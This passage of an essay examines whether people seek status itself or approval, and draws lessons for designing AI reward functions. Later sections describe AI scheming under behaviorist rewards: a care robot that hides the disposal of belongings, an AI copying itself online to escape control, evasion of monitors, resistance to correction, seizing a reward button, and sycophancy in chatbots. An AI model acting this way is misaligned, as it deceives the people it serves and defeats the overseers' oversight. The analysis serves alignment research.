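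Finding such cells would support the first steps of the theory but not the later ones, since an animal could attend to others without reading their feelings. To test those later steps, researchers would need to switch the cells off. If Byrnes is right, an animal with the cells off should still seek food and avoid pain, but should no longer find another animal's pleasure rewarding. Even that result would mainly be evidence about compassion. Only people can report whether they want to be admired, and the small cell groups Byrnes has in mind are much harder to study in a human brain.

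## Is status itself what people are drawn to?

Genes that can make a learned thought rewarding might make people want status itself, or something that usually comes with it, such as another person's approval. The two motives lead to similar lives, but different things would satisfy them. In March 2024, Eli Tyre started an argument about this on the forum LessWrong with a post called *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*.

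### A goal that survived civilization

AI researchers often use evolution as an example of failed alignment, in which a learning system doesn't pursue the intended goal. Natural selection favors inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how well a person's genes spread, including through relatives. Yet people use condoms to have sex without having children. Tyre thought evolution had done much better at making people pursue status. People in very different cultures learn what earns prestige there and plan for it, sometimes over decades, in careers their ancestors could not have imagined. This made him less confident that evolution had simply failed at alignment.

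After many readers objected, Tyre called the post badly written and made a narrower claim. He thinks status is a counterexample to the idea that genes can only instill desires for things close to the senses, such as sweetness. He had heard people use that idea to argue that evolution could never have made humans want fitness. A man who finds a woman sexy doesn't stop when he learns she is infertile, so his desire seems to track her looks and not the fertility they once indicated. But nobody can list the sights and sounds that indicate status, and people seek prestige on internet forums where they never see one another's faces. Tyre adds that evolution still failed to align humans to fitness, and that his argument doesn't show that aligning AI is easy.

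He offers two possible reasons why people ended up wanting status rather than fitness. A desire for status may have done more for our ancestors' reproduction, or it may have been easier for genes to encode. Byrnes supports the second by pointing out that a person's fitness can only be observed after death, so a brain could never learn from experience which of its plans had raised fitness. A child, however, can see within seconds whether her father is pleased.

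### Drawing the target around the arrow

Some readers objected that status was never the target of natural selection. Similarly, an AI system that reliably pursues paperclips is not a success for its designers if they never intended that goal. Tyre agrees with this objection, which refutes the title of his post but not its narrower claim that genes can direct a person's planning toward a learned, abstract concept.

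Tyre himself raised a more serious problem in a footnote, which is that "status" may just be our name for whatever people turned out to seek. If so, he has defined the target to fit the result. The blogger dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, shows the flaw in this reasoning by applying it to short videos. People today spend hours watching them, but that doesn't mean evolution did well at making people watch them.

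As a safeguard, dynomight counts only lasting goals that strongly affected reproduction among our ancestors, and takes seven of them from a list by psychologists. He then scores how strongly people still pursue each one. He gives status 10 out of 10, parenting 7, and having friends and family 6. The scores average 8.2. He says he made these numbers up, so they are one person's impression.

Status probably belongs on the list, since influential Tsimane men had more surviving children. But dynomight describes the goal as being "liked and respected", which is at least as close to approval as to rank. His safeguard therefore helps show that people still pursue something that mattered to their ancestors, but not whether that something is status or approval.

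A better definition of status would not mention what people seek. Winegard (2020) proposes that people evolved mental mechanisms for judging how much each person adds to a coalition, and that they defer to those who add more. Researchers could then identify who has status by observing who defers to whom, and ask separately whether anybody wants to be deferred to. The answer could be no, so the claim that people want status would not be true by definition.

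A reviewer of the post argues that the order is reversed: if human genes had produced different behavior, we would have called *that* behavior status. As evidence that people don't want status in general, the reviewer reports learning that grooming marks status in some primates and feeling no urge to be groomed. This example is weak because someone who wants deference from the people around him has no reason to seek grooming unless they treat it as a sign of rank, and Tyre already accepts that the signs of rank are local.

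A related complaint is that status can explain anything after the fact. If a man spends the evening with friends, he is improving his standing among them, and if he works late, he is after a promotion. A defender of the status explanation replied that it still makes a prediction, because most things the man could do that evening wouldn't raise his status. That is true, but the prediction is loose, and we would predict nearly the same behavior if he wanted approval instead.

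### One goal or a collection of wants

Suppose Bob wants to sit at the cool kids' table at lunch and dreams at dinner of being a movie star. An observer would say that Bob wants status both times. Byrnes, who uses this example in his replies to Tyre, doubts that anything in Bob's brain has to connect the two wishes. When Bob imagines either future, circuitry in his brainstem or hypothalamus marks it as desirable, and he plans accordingly. Similarly, a caveman could plan carefully to get meat one day and vegetables another without having a concept of eating that covers both.

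Tyre answers that people pursue whatever is prestigious, even when it takes very different forms, which suggests a single concept connected to planning. He admits that a collection of narrower desires could produce the same pattern, and calls this the null hypothesis. Byrnes's account can also explain the pattern without coincidence, since one innate circuit could mark all these prestigious futures as desirable for the same reason.

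Another commenter thinks that Tyre has conflated several claims. People can have a motive that depends on their understanding of the world, and they can plan for years to satisfy it. Neither fact implies that all their status-related motives serve one purpose, or that this purpose exactly matches some independent definition of status. Tyre's examples support the first two claims, but he is attacking the view that evolution left people with a jumble of separate desires, which mostly concerns the last two.

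This seems right, and we can test it. If Bob had a single goal of maximizing status, he should treat different sources of status as substitutes. A place at the cool table should partly make up for a failed audition, and if he learned that surgeons outrank actors, he should start losing interest in acting. If he has separate wishes, neither should happen. Evidence that dominance and prestige give different kinds of pleasure already makes a single goal less likely.

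### Hobbies, forums and video games

If evolution gave people status itself as a goal, imitations of status should not satisfy them. A reader of Tyre's post suggested three activities that might satisfy people this way: arguing with strangers on internet forums, mastering an obscure hobby, and playing the hero in a computer game.

Forums and model-railway clubs are poor examples of people pursuing something that only resembles status. Their members are real people, and someone they respect has status in the group even if nobody outside it cares. A game in which villagers cheer the hero is a better example because the villagers don't exist. If players enjoy the cheering for the same reason that they enjoy applause from real people, then the drive for status responds to something that only resembles admiration. But people also play such games for the story, the challenge or the company of other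 players. To isolate the effect of admiration, researchers could remove the villagers' praise and see whether people play less.

A commenter also noticed that Tyre judges the two goals by different standards. He looks for behavior that fails to serve fitness, such as using condoms, but for behavior that does serve status, such as building careers. Someone who did the reverse could point out that many people plan their lives around having children, and that many devote themselves to a distant celebrity who will never hear of them.

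Modern life is also not an independent test of the desire for status, because people built much of it with that desire in mind. Schools, armies and companies give grades, medals and titles partly because these make people work. Since institutions keep supplying such targets, it is less surprising that people who desire status still find something to pursue. But a desire may stop serving its old function even when people design things to satisfy it. Sweets made to satisfy the taste for sugar, for example, are often bad for health.

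*We Moderns Are Status-Mad*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes a possible misfire on a much larger scale. High-ranking primates suffer less stress, get sick less often and live longer. The post connects this to the long fall in human mortality since the industrial revolution, as if modern people's bodies were responding to a rise in rank. People can't all have risen above one another, so such a response would have to depend on something other than relative standing. The post argues that medicine, nutrition and clean water explain this fall poorly, but even if that is right, it would not show that feeling high-ranking caused it.

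### Approval or prestige as the root motive

In 2026, Byrnes restated his view that people have an innate motive behind status-seeking, but that status is too abstract for genes to have made it the target. He treats the desire for prestige as one of several results of Approval Reward, along with wanting credit, avoiding blame, following norms and taking pride in oneself. In his model these all arise in the same way, so none is a means to another.

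He also explains why genes can't easily use the same method to instill abstract goals in general. Approval Reward depends on the overlap between thinking of one's own happiness and thinking of someone else's, but inclusive genetic fitness doesn't overlap in this way with anything a person feels. Tyre may be right that people can come to pursue something abstract, but this method may work only for a small set of social goals.

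In the rival view, prestige is the goal and everything else on Byrnes's list is a way to get it. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that status explains much of human behavior. His *Status Explains Lots* applies the idea to schooling, among other things, and cites Twitter polls in which people rated their college teachers as more impressive than their job supervisors at the time by 7 to 2. Those polls are evidence that teachers have prestige, but not evidence of what students want.

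The difference is easy to miss in ordinary life, such as when you bring Zoe good news. If prestige is the goal, you enjoy telling her because she will think better of you afterward. If Byrnes is right, her pleasure as she looks at you is already the reward, and any gain in her opinion of you is a bonus.

People often deny that they are trying to impress anyone. Defenders of the prestige view reply that humans evolved to deceive themselves about this, since people are more convincing when they sincerely believe they are modest. Byrnes thinks genes couldn't produce such a specific self-deception. He compares the task to editing an image classifier's training code to make it confused about the tires of one model of car and nothing else. The code sets up the learning, but the classifier learns about tires from the pictures. This is a good argument against a *dedicated* mechanism for self-deception.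 But Byrnes accepts that people engage in motivated reasoning, and if admitting to vanity makes others approve of them less, they could learn to avoid noticing it. Their denials are therefore still weak evidence against the prestige view.

In 2025, Byrnes called his disagreement with the prestige view minor because both views predict more or less the same behavior. By 2026 he was citing cases where he thinks their predictions differ. Some people stand up for a principle even though they expect everyone to scorn them for it, and some care how a cartoon character would judge them. A defender of the prestige view can say that people in the first case hope to earn a reputation for integrity eventually. The second case is harder to explain that way, since a cartoon character can't defer to anyone, but Byrnes offers it as an observation, without data on how common it is.

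### Cases that separate status from approval

The table compares a desire for status itself with Byrnes's Approval Reward in three situations where the two should come apart.

| Situation | If people want status itself | If people want to feel approved of |
|---|---|---|
| A good deed that nobody will ever discover | No reward | A weak reward from imagining what others would think |
| Empty praise from a chatbot | No reward once the user remembers that nobody is impressed | A reward if the user's brain reacts to the chatbot as it does to a person |
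| Influence over people who dislike you | A reward, if status includes influence | Unpleasant, unless fear is rewarding too |

In the experiments on donating and sharing, an audience usually made non-autistic adults and five-year-olds more generous. Some of their remaining generosity in private could come from imagined approval. Byrnes thinks such feelings persist even when people know nobody will find out, much as someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may stay nervous. But sympathy for the recipient would also explain a secret gift, and a habit formed to gain status could continue in private for a while.

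A cleaner experiment would use a rule that helps nobody and that people could break without being caught. Some participants would first think about someone they admire who has died and who cared about the rule. If imagined approval matters, they should obey the rule more often than the other participants. The dead can't raise anyone's standing, so a desire for status gives no reason to expect a difference.

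Byrnes mentions chatbots as a case where approval and status could diverge, and thinks people might become addicted to flattering digital friends. A reader of dynomight's essay is more optimistic. The reader says most people would happily eat a sweet with no calories but would find the idea of AI friends horrifying, perhaps because humans have evolved a resistance to substitutes for what matters most to them. But this is an impression of what people would endorse, and people can enjoy things they disapprove of. People may also welcome a chatbot's praise because it seems to contain information, for example that an essay is ready to hand in, and both accounts allow for that. To rule this out, researchers could tell users that the chatbot praises every essay in the same words, then measure whether they will still wait or pay to hear it.

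The evidence on influence without affection is better, but it supports more than one explanation. Popular bullies show that people can gain influence in ways that make them disliked. They may want the influence itself, the things it gets them or, if Byrnes is right about a drive to feel feared, other people's fear. If status means only respect and admiration, a despised boss has little of it, and both columns of the table predict that he will be dissatisfied.

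A person with secret influence would be neither feared nor admired. Suppose a city council follows the advice in anonymous reports, and nobody wonders who writes them. A person who wanted influence for its own sake should find writing them satisfying. Neither of Byrnes's drives would reward her directly, because nobody has any feelings about her, although she might enjoy imagining how the councilors would react if they knew. An experimenter could offer people a choice between writing such reports and receiving public credit for advice that the council ignores, with the same pay for both.

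## Which drives should be written into a reward function, and which left to learning?

Natural selection favors genes that spread. Food, sex and admiration matter to that process only as means, yet people enjoy them for their own sake. Similarly, engineers who write a reward function can reward an AI system only for the result they want, or also for things that usually lead to it.

### Why reward a means at all?

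Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why evolution would make people enjoy anything except having successful descendants. In their model, an animal can accept or refuse an opportunity, such as a risky chance to eat. It survives to reproduce with probability *p* if it accepts and *q* if it refuses, but it has to estimate both from unreliable signals. Success is worth 1 to the animal, and it may also get some extra pleasure, *y*, from the act of eating. It therefore eats whenever:

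estimated *p* − estimated *q* + *y* > 0

If the animal interprets its signals correctly, the best value of *y*, its liking for food, is zero, because any liking would only distort its choices. If it misreads its signals, a liking for food can correct the error. The best *y* makes the animal indifferent exactly when eating and refusing give it the same chance on average.

In one of their examples, refusing always gives a one-in-three chance of success. The chance after accepting is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The animal knows this chance exactly, but its estimate of the chance after refusing is pure noise, also spread evenly from 0 to 1. Without any liking for food, the animal succeeds 50 percent of the time. The best *y* is 1/3, which raises this to about 52.5 percent. An animal that knew the true chance after refusing would succeed about 55.6 percent of the time, so the added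 pleasure makes up for less than half of the loss from not knowing it.

The best reward for a means therefore depends on how badly the animal would misjudge close decisions without it, not on how valuable the means is. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that people need no innate taste for courtship if they like sex and know that courtship leads to it. Likewise, if our ancestors understood what respect would bring them, an innate reward for respect would have added little. Such a reward would have helped if they tended to underrate respect, perhaps because the damage from a bad reputation can take years to appear. Samuelson and Swinkels mention status only in passing, but they suggest that people may understand social structure better than the risks of hunting, which would slightly weaken the case for an innate drive for status.

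Giving animals better knowledge instead would have been much harder for evolution. Selection can slightly increase animals' liking for carrots without their knowing why carrots are good for them. To build in the reason, it would have to produce a brain born with knowledge of vitamin A and health. Engineers are less restricted, since they can let a system read a nutrition textbook.

### Searching for the best reward

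In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) define an optimal reward function as the one that leads a given learner to the highest average fitness across the environments it might face. One of their simulations shows that this function need not reward fitness itself.

An agent lives on a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water is in another, and their positions vary between simulated worlds. Each time the agent eats, its fitness rises by 1 and it is hungry again a step later. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. The agent has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty at each step after a drink.

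The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is nearly always hungry, so the top row matters most for how the function treats thirst. In that row, being thirsty lowers the reward by 0.04. Over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, agents with this reward function ate more than agents with any reward function that ignored thirst. Only a narrow range of penalties helped. When the penalty was too large, agents drank so often that they ate too little.

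The agents' learning rule would eventually have found the value of water from the reward for food alone, but the penalty helped because a lifetime is short. In another simulation, food came in closed boxes, and in one version no food appeared during the first half of the agent's life. The best reward function rewarded opening boxes, so agents already knew how to open them when the food arrived. A child whose reputation will matter mostly in adulthood might similarly benefit from an early reward for building it.

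The simulations also suggest which drives to put in the reward function and which to leave to learning. The best reward function took water into account because water mattered in every world, but each agent had to learn where the water was because its location varied. Human status-seeking would fit this pattern if people inherited a wish for others' good opinion and learned what earns it, such as cattle or job titles. But Singh and colleagues have not shown that people needed such a reward. Without it, a child may still learn quickly enough that it is useful to please adults.

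*Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* describes another automated search, which also found rewards that helped agents learn better than the task's own reward did. Such searches require many simulated lifetimes in which failure does no harm, and a trusted measure of success, which engineers usually lack when they want a machine to treat people well.

### A robot that keeps someone comfortable

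Suppose engineers are building a robot to look after Ruth, who is 80 and lives alone. It can cook, fetch things, adjust the heating and call for help. The engineers train it in test apartments with healthy volunteers who say so when something is wrong. They could use at least three methods to give it a drive to keep people comfortable.

One option is to reward a sensory cue. The robot earns reward for every minute its camera detects a relaxed face, and learns that tea, a warm room and a chat tend to produce one.

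Another option is to reward a learned estimate of comfort. The engineers record the volunteers and ask them to rate their comfort every few minutes. They then train a model to predict the ratings from faces, voices, room temperature and recent events, and use its prediction as the reward.

The engineers could also reward only a final outcome, such as a customer renewing her contract at the end of the month. Comfortable customers tend to renew, so the robot may learn to keep them comfortable. It would learn slowly, because it gets at most 12 rewards a year from each customer.

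All three designs could work well in the test apartments. Ruth's home differs from them in several ways:

| New condition | Reward for a relaxed face | Reward for estimated comfort | Reward for renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth stays in a room without the robot | No reward, so the robot has a reason to bring her back into view | Works if the model can infer her comfort from other signs | Changes nothing unless it affects renewal |
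| An illness stiffens her face | Good care stops earning reward | Works if her voice and words are informative enough | Changes nothing unless it affects renewal |
| The robot can get sedatives | A drowsy face may count as relaxed | Depends on whether the model can tell sedation from rest | Sedation pays if Ruth still renews |
| Her son takes over the contract | No effect | No effect | The robot has a reason to please the son instead |

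The learned estimate handles these conditions best, but its mistakes are the hardest to foresee. Engineers can guess what a face detector will confuse with a relaxed face, but they are less likely to guess every unusual situation that a model trained on thousands of recordings will mistake for comfort. A robot that tries many ways of raising its score may find some of those situations.

The reward for renewal has a different weakness, because it gives the robot no reason to keep Ruth comfortable once her comfort stops affecting whether she renews. For example, the robot could make her dependent on it, and she would then renew however she felt.

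Engineers can also combine a cue with a learned estimate, as the gosling's brain seems to do when it learns to recognize its mother. During the first months, they could use relaxed faces and spoken complaints to train a model of Ruth's comfort. They could then reward the robot based on the model's output, even when she is out of sight.

### What each account of status would mean for engineers

If people learn to want status because it helps them get other things they want, human development resembles the reward for renewal. Engineers who relied on this method would have to specify the motive through the training conditions and keep those conditions in place. A child learns to care what adults think while depending on them for nearly everything, so a machine that could get what it wanted without people might never acquire the motive, or might lose it.

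If people have an innate drive for status itself, the reward function contains most of the specification. Writing the goal into the reward function works well when a simple rule can identify that goal. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Swapping the signs would make it extremely good at losing. But nobody knows how to write such a rule for esteem or comfort.

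If a simpler innate drive acts on learned concepts, engineers need a crude signal, a learned model, and a way to connect the reward to the right concept inside the model, which is the symbol grounding problem. Byrnes considers several solutions in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). One is to give a system emotions of its own and let it use them to learn to recognize other people's, as he thinks the brain does. Another is to let a system watch many videos of people, then have engineers find and label its concepts of emotion by hand. Byrnes leans toward the second, which evolution couldn't use because genes can't inspect an individual brain after it has learned.

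Engineers don't have to copy people, so they could choose a mixed design even if human status-seeking is entirely learned. Byrnes would leave out spite and probably status-seeking, but he would consider rewarding a system for resolving its own confusion. Any capable planner will try to avoid confusion even without that reward, because understanding helps with almost every goal. But he thinks that someone who enjoys understanding for its own sake may come to take pride in telling others the truth. If he is right, a drive can be worth adding for the other motives it leads to. Samuelson and Swinkels's model doesn't include this reason.

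A reader of Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) thinks Byrnes expects too much of the reward function. The reader would treat it as a starting point and then teach an AI system values over time, as people do with children. Byrnes agrees that training conditions matter but thinks they can't make up for a bad reward function. He again cites twin research, but his better reason is that a system that keeps learning will eventually leave its training environment, and its designers can't control what it learns from the rest of the world.

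### Can a system learn not to get caught?

All three robot designs base reward on the robot's behavior and its effects, and ignore what the robot is thinking. Byrnes calls such reward functions "behaviorist". In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that they would eventually lead a powerful AI system to scheme, meaning it would pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control or do serious harm.

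Suppose Ruth's robot also gets 1 point for every piece of clutter it removes from her home, but loses 5 points if she notices that it has thrown away something of hers. She notices nine times out of ten, so the robot loses an average of 3.5 points each time it throws away one of her things. A robot that couldn't tell one object from another would learn to stop. But if it learns that she never misses the old letters at the back of a drawer, it will keep throwing them away, because each one earns it a full point. The engineers wanted to penalize throwing away her belongings, but the penalty applies only when she notices.

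Byrnes thinks the same process could lead to much worse behavior. If a system secretly copied itself onto the internet, the copy could gather money and computing power for it, which would help with almost any goal. He admits that this argument isn't conclusive, because a learning system doesn't always find the most effective strategy. After a reader's criticism, he also put less weight on the claim that small evasions lead smoothly to large ones. The argument that flawed detection leads to petty concealment is convincing, since it follows from ordinary learning. It is less certain that the system would go on to plan to seize power, because that also depends on how it generalizes and on its other goals.

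Engineers could set traps by giving the system chances to misbehave that look safe, then penalizing it when it takes them. Byrnes replies that a prisoner who has been punished for several failed escapes will still leave if a riot kills the guards and the gate stands open, because the punishments taught him which escapes fail but didn't make him like prison. The analogy is imperfect, because the prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him, whereas traps could affect an AI system while its desires are still forming. But the robot would still earn points for clearing clutter, so it would have a reason to look for objects that Ruth won't miss.

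Byrnes questions the hope that a system would learn "follow the rules" before the more complicated "follow the rules unless nobody will find out". He points out that game-playing programs already learn rules with exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. He also doubts that honesty is the simpler lesson. People react when they catch a lie, so the connection between detection and penalty is easy to learn.

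Better monitoring is a more promising answer. AI assistants could help people catch misbehavior, and Byrnes concedes that this might stop a system from becoming much worse during training. He still expects the system to learn to avoid detection, because no monitor is perfect. But an imperfect monitor may be enough if its misses are random, because the system then can't tell which violations are safe, and a large enough penalty makes all of them not worth the risk. Byrnes's argument is strongest when a system can predict what its monitor will miss, which becomes more likely as the system gets smarter than the monitor.

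Engineers might also train a system to care only about short tasks, where secretly gaining power would not help. Byrnes rejects one such proposal, Myopic Optimization from Non-myopic Approval (MONA), mainly because he thinks it would make systems less capable. That objection is mostly about usefulness, and some developers might accept a less capable system.

### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes instead proposes a reward function that also depends on what the system is thinking. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he imagines a supernatural being offering him a bubble tea for his spouse if he presses a button that destroys a distant planet of peaceful aliens. Nobody would ever know, but he would refuse because the thought of what he had done would be unpleasant by itself. Similarly, Ruth's robot could lose points whenever its network represented the thought that she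 would be upset if she knew what it was doing, which would give it a reason to leave the letters alone.

One reader guesses that at least 1 to 5 percent of people would keep pressing the button as the offers got worse. The reader thinks people behave well largely because others catch them when they don't, and because they depend on one another to live. Byrnes mostly agrees, and says he uses human kindness only to show that kind motives are possible. The example doesn't show how they arise. If people learned to dislike harming others during years of depending on them, engineers might have to reproduce that dependence.

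Rewarding thoughts isn't always safer. Curiosity, for example, rewards a system for what it learns, and Byrnes thinks it makes a powerful system harder to control. He also says he has struggled to explain exactly why human social rewards don't lead to scheming. Part of his answer is that the brain updates these rewards only at certain times.

### Correcting desires too much or too little

Byrnes expects brain-like AI systems to use two kinds of learning. One builds knowledge of the world, and the other changes the system's goals as it receives rewards. Engineers have to decide how long to let the second continue.

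If the training never stops, the system's desires fit the reward function ever more closely, including its mistakes. Suppose Ruth's ratings keep training the model of her comfort. The robot might learn to ask for a rating just after dessert, or when she is afraid of losing its help. In Byrnes's extreme example, an AI system kidnaps people's families to force them to give it good feedback. He calls this problem "over-sculpting".

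If the engineers stop the process, the system's desires still rest on old concepts while its knowledge and the world keep changing. Suppose they freeze the model of comfort, and a few years later Ruth gets a headset that makes her bedroom look like a beach. The old recordings don't show whether wearing it all day counts as comfort in the sense the engineers meant. A person could think about the case and see how they felt about it. Byrnes worries that a machine without human-like social drives would settle the question almost at random. He calls this "under-sculpting".

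Byrnes thinks the brain partly avoids the dilemma by updating its model of other people only when they are physically present. Someone can therefore benefit from betraying an absent friend without learning that the friend's feelings don't matter. Engineers could similarly update the model of comfort only during supervised visits. The robot would then have fewer chances to distort the model, but the model could become outdated between visits.

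A system might also interfere with its own training. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, so he never has the experience that would change his desires. An AI system that understood its training could avoid corrections in the same way. This would help if its desires were already good, but it could prevent engineers from fixing bad ones.

One reader notes that a system can have both problems at once, so a compromise between them may not be safe. In 2026, Byrnes still found both sides of the dilemma unacceptable. A reader of *Reward Function Design*, his companion to the call for a new field, suggests building systems that treat reward as evidence of what is valuable, not as the value itself. Such a system would account for possible errors in its reward and might be less likely to take irreversible actions. But its designers would still have to specify what the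 reward is evidence of, which brings back the grounding problem.

### Do language models need the same drives?

Byrnes makes these arguments mainly about systems that learn what they want from reward, as he thinks people do. Language models first learn to predict a huge amount of human text, so before they receive any reward, they can already use concepts such as comfort and honesty and imitate people who care about those things.

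This makes a learned estimate much easier to build. A reader of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* describes how one language model can judge another's answers against written principles and turn its judgment into a reward. In the reader's view, text gives a model many possible ways to behave, and reward selects among them. But if the judge sees only the answers, the reward is still behaviorist in Byrnes's sense, and a model could learn to satisfy the judge instead of the principles.

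Byrnes argued in 2025 that training on human approval had not produced the scheming he feared because language models got most of their abilities from text and this training changed them only slightly. He was more worried about rewards for tasks a program can check, such as passing a software test. Models trained that way had already lied and cheated, and he expected the good influence of human text to weaken as such training increased. So his concern about scheming should apply more strongly to models that get more of their abilities from reward.

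Another reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* doubts that good values have to come from social drives. For most of history, people with ordinary human instincts tolerated slavery they could see. The reader thinks much of morality came later, from culture and argument, and would rather see the world ruled by something with the morals of the language model Claude Opus than by a randomly chosen person. Byrnes replies that people absorb culture because their innate drives make them want to, for example by making them copy people they admire. Language models copy culture without such a drive. If that copying survives later training, engineers could specify some motives by choosing the training text, which has no close equivalent in a child's development.

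Samuelson and Swinkels's model also suggests that a language model should need fewer rewards for the means to an end than an animal does, because it already knows a great deal about which actions lead to which results. Engineers could then concentrate on rewarding the end itself, if they could measure it. If they have to rely on a judge instead, the same knowledge could help the model predict which of its mistakes the judge will miss.

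Language models are also poor evidence about human status-seeking because they learn from text that people wrote. A model that boasts or asks for praise may be imitating those people, who may have had an innate drive for status. Its behavior therefore doesn't show that status-seeking can arise without such a drive.

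## Would a drive for human approval make an AI system safer?

Companies already use human approval to train language models. But a system rewarded for winning people's approval may not care what they think, just as a salesman on commission may not care about his customers. Current models therefore show what can go wrong when models are trained to win approval, but they are weaker evidence about a system with a built-in drive like the one Byrnes proposes for people.

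### From ratings to flattery

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers train it to imitate a broad set of ideal responses. Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, quotes OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describing this step. Ratings come next. People, or another model standing in for them, compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers so that:

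chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behavior.

Suppose that raters choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 55 percent of the time. The reward model will learn to score flattery about 0.2 higher. If the language model flatters in half of its answers at first, ideal training multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.2 / penalty strength). The model then flatters in 88 percent of its answers if the penalty strength is 0.1, and in 98 percent if it is 0.05. These invented numbers illustrate how a slight preference among raters can lead a model to flatter almost all the time.

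Sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared advice from 11 leading models with advice from people. The models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own, those who talked to a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the conflict. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Developers who train on such ratings will therefore tend to reward advice that makes people less willing to repair conflicts.

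*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reviews other ways to measure sycophancy. SYCON Bench tests how quickly a model changes its position when a user keeps pushing, and ELEPHANT tests how far a model protects the self-image users want. In one ELEPHANT test, models were given each side's account of a moral conflict in turn, and in 48 percent of cases they told both sides that they were in the right. Another study found high rates of sycophantic messages in the chat logs of people psychologically harmed by chatbots, though such logs can't show how common the problem is among ordinary users.

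The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

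*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI went ahead with the model because users in a trial liked it, even though some testers had noticed that it seemed slightly off. A trial that measures approval is a poor test of whether a model has become too good at winning approval.

### Does a sycophantic model want approval?

The simplest explanation of these results is habit. Answers with praise and agreement scored well in training, so the model produces more of them, and it can do this without representing whether anyone is pleased. Alternatively, the model might predict how a person will react and choose its words to get a good reaction. Under either explanation, we would expect flattery in ordinary conversations, and we would expect it to increase when the rewards changed, as it did in the GPT-4o episode.

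Researchers could distinguish a drive for approval from a habit of flattery by changing what earns approval. Suppose a user reacts coldly to praise but warmly to any answer that contains a chart, even a useless one. A model with a habit of flattery should keep praising her, while one with a drive for approval should start drawing charts. Researchers could also tell a model that only a computer program will read its answer. Continued flattery would suggest habit, but if the flattery stopped, the result would be harder to interpret, because a model that had merely learned when praise is appropriate would stop too.

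The best evidence that a model wants approval would come from inside the model. If researchers found a part of its network that predicted approval, they could artificially raise or lower that prediction. A model that wanted approval should then change its behavior in many ways, including ways that had never earned approval in training.

A model might also want approval from someone other than the user, such as the grader that scores its answers. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* mentions signs of this motive in existing models and suggests that developers could satisfy it. If an AI system wants a high score, developers can easily give it one. The essay says this would stop working once such systems were vastly more powerful than humanity. It would also work less well on a system that wanted sincere admiration, because developers can't admire something just by deciding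 to.

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, a late-2025 post, Byrnes distinguishes more sharply between training an AI on approval and giving it a drive for approval. He imagines secretly pressing a reward button whenever he notices his robot following a rule. He thinks the robot would learn only to want him to *notice* it following rules. If it could see the button, it would learn to want the button pressed, and might eventually seize it. Approval Reward is different because it also responds to a person's own thoughts, so people can feel proud or ashamed when nobody is watching.

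One reader of the post disagrees and calls training on human ratings "basically pure Approval Reward training". In both, the reward comes from people's approval, but a rating depends only on what the model wrote, so the model can get a high rating by lying convincingly.

### Societies of agents that punish one another

In 2022, Raphael Köster and colleagues described simulated agents that learned from one another's disapproval. The agents foraged for berries, and one kind was poisonous. The poison took effect only after a delay, so the agents had trouble connecting it with the berry. They learned to avoid the berry better when eating it was taboo, meaning that other agents would punish them for it. Adding a taboo against a harmless berry improved the group's results further, because it gave agents more practice at enforcing rules.

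In 2023, Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues published a design closer to an approval drive. Each agent saw who punished whom and learned to classify behavior as approved or disapproved of by the group. The designers also gave each agent a motive to punish in line with the group. The agents developed norms, which helped them cooperate under some conditions.

In 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had language models play a game in which they could give resources to other players after seeing how those players had recently behaved. Over successive generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated more than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. Only the Claude groups did even better when players could spend resources to punish one another. All the models were trained on a great deal of writing about human cooperation, so they weren't learning norms from scratch.

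These simulations show that disapproval can teach agents things they would learn only slowly from their own experience. However, the agents were about equally powerful, and none could stop the others from punishing it. The harmless berry also shows that agents can learn to enforce a rule whether or not it does any good.

### Why most people aren't ruthless

Many AI safety researchers expect a capable goal-directed system to protect its goals, gather power and resist interference, because doing so helps achieve almost any goal. They call this "instrumental convergence". Byrnes agrees with them, but he thinks they have to explain why most people don't behave this way. His explanation in *6 reasons* is Approval Reward, which he also uses to explain several differences between human intuition and alignment theory.

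A machine that wants only to cure cancer has a reason to keep wanting this until it succeeds, so it should resist anyone who tries to give it another goal. People often welcome changes to their goals and describe them as growing up or becoming more open-minded. Byrnes thinks our opinions about our own desires come mostly from imagining what our friends and idols would think of them, so if they admire people who grow, we want to grow. He adds that Approval Reward can also make goals more stable. For example, someone who wants to impress a particular person next year has a reason to keep that desire until then.

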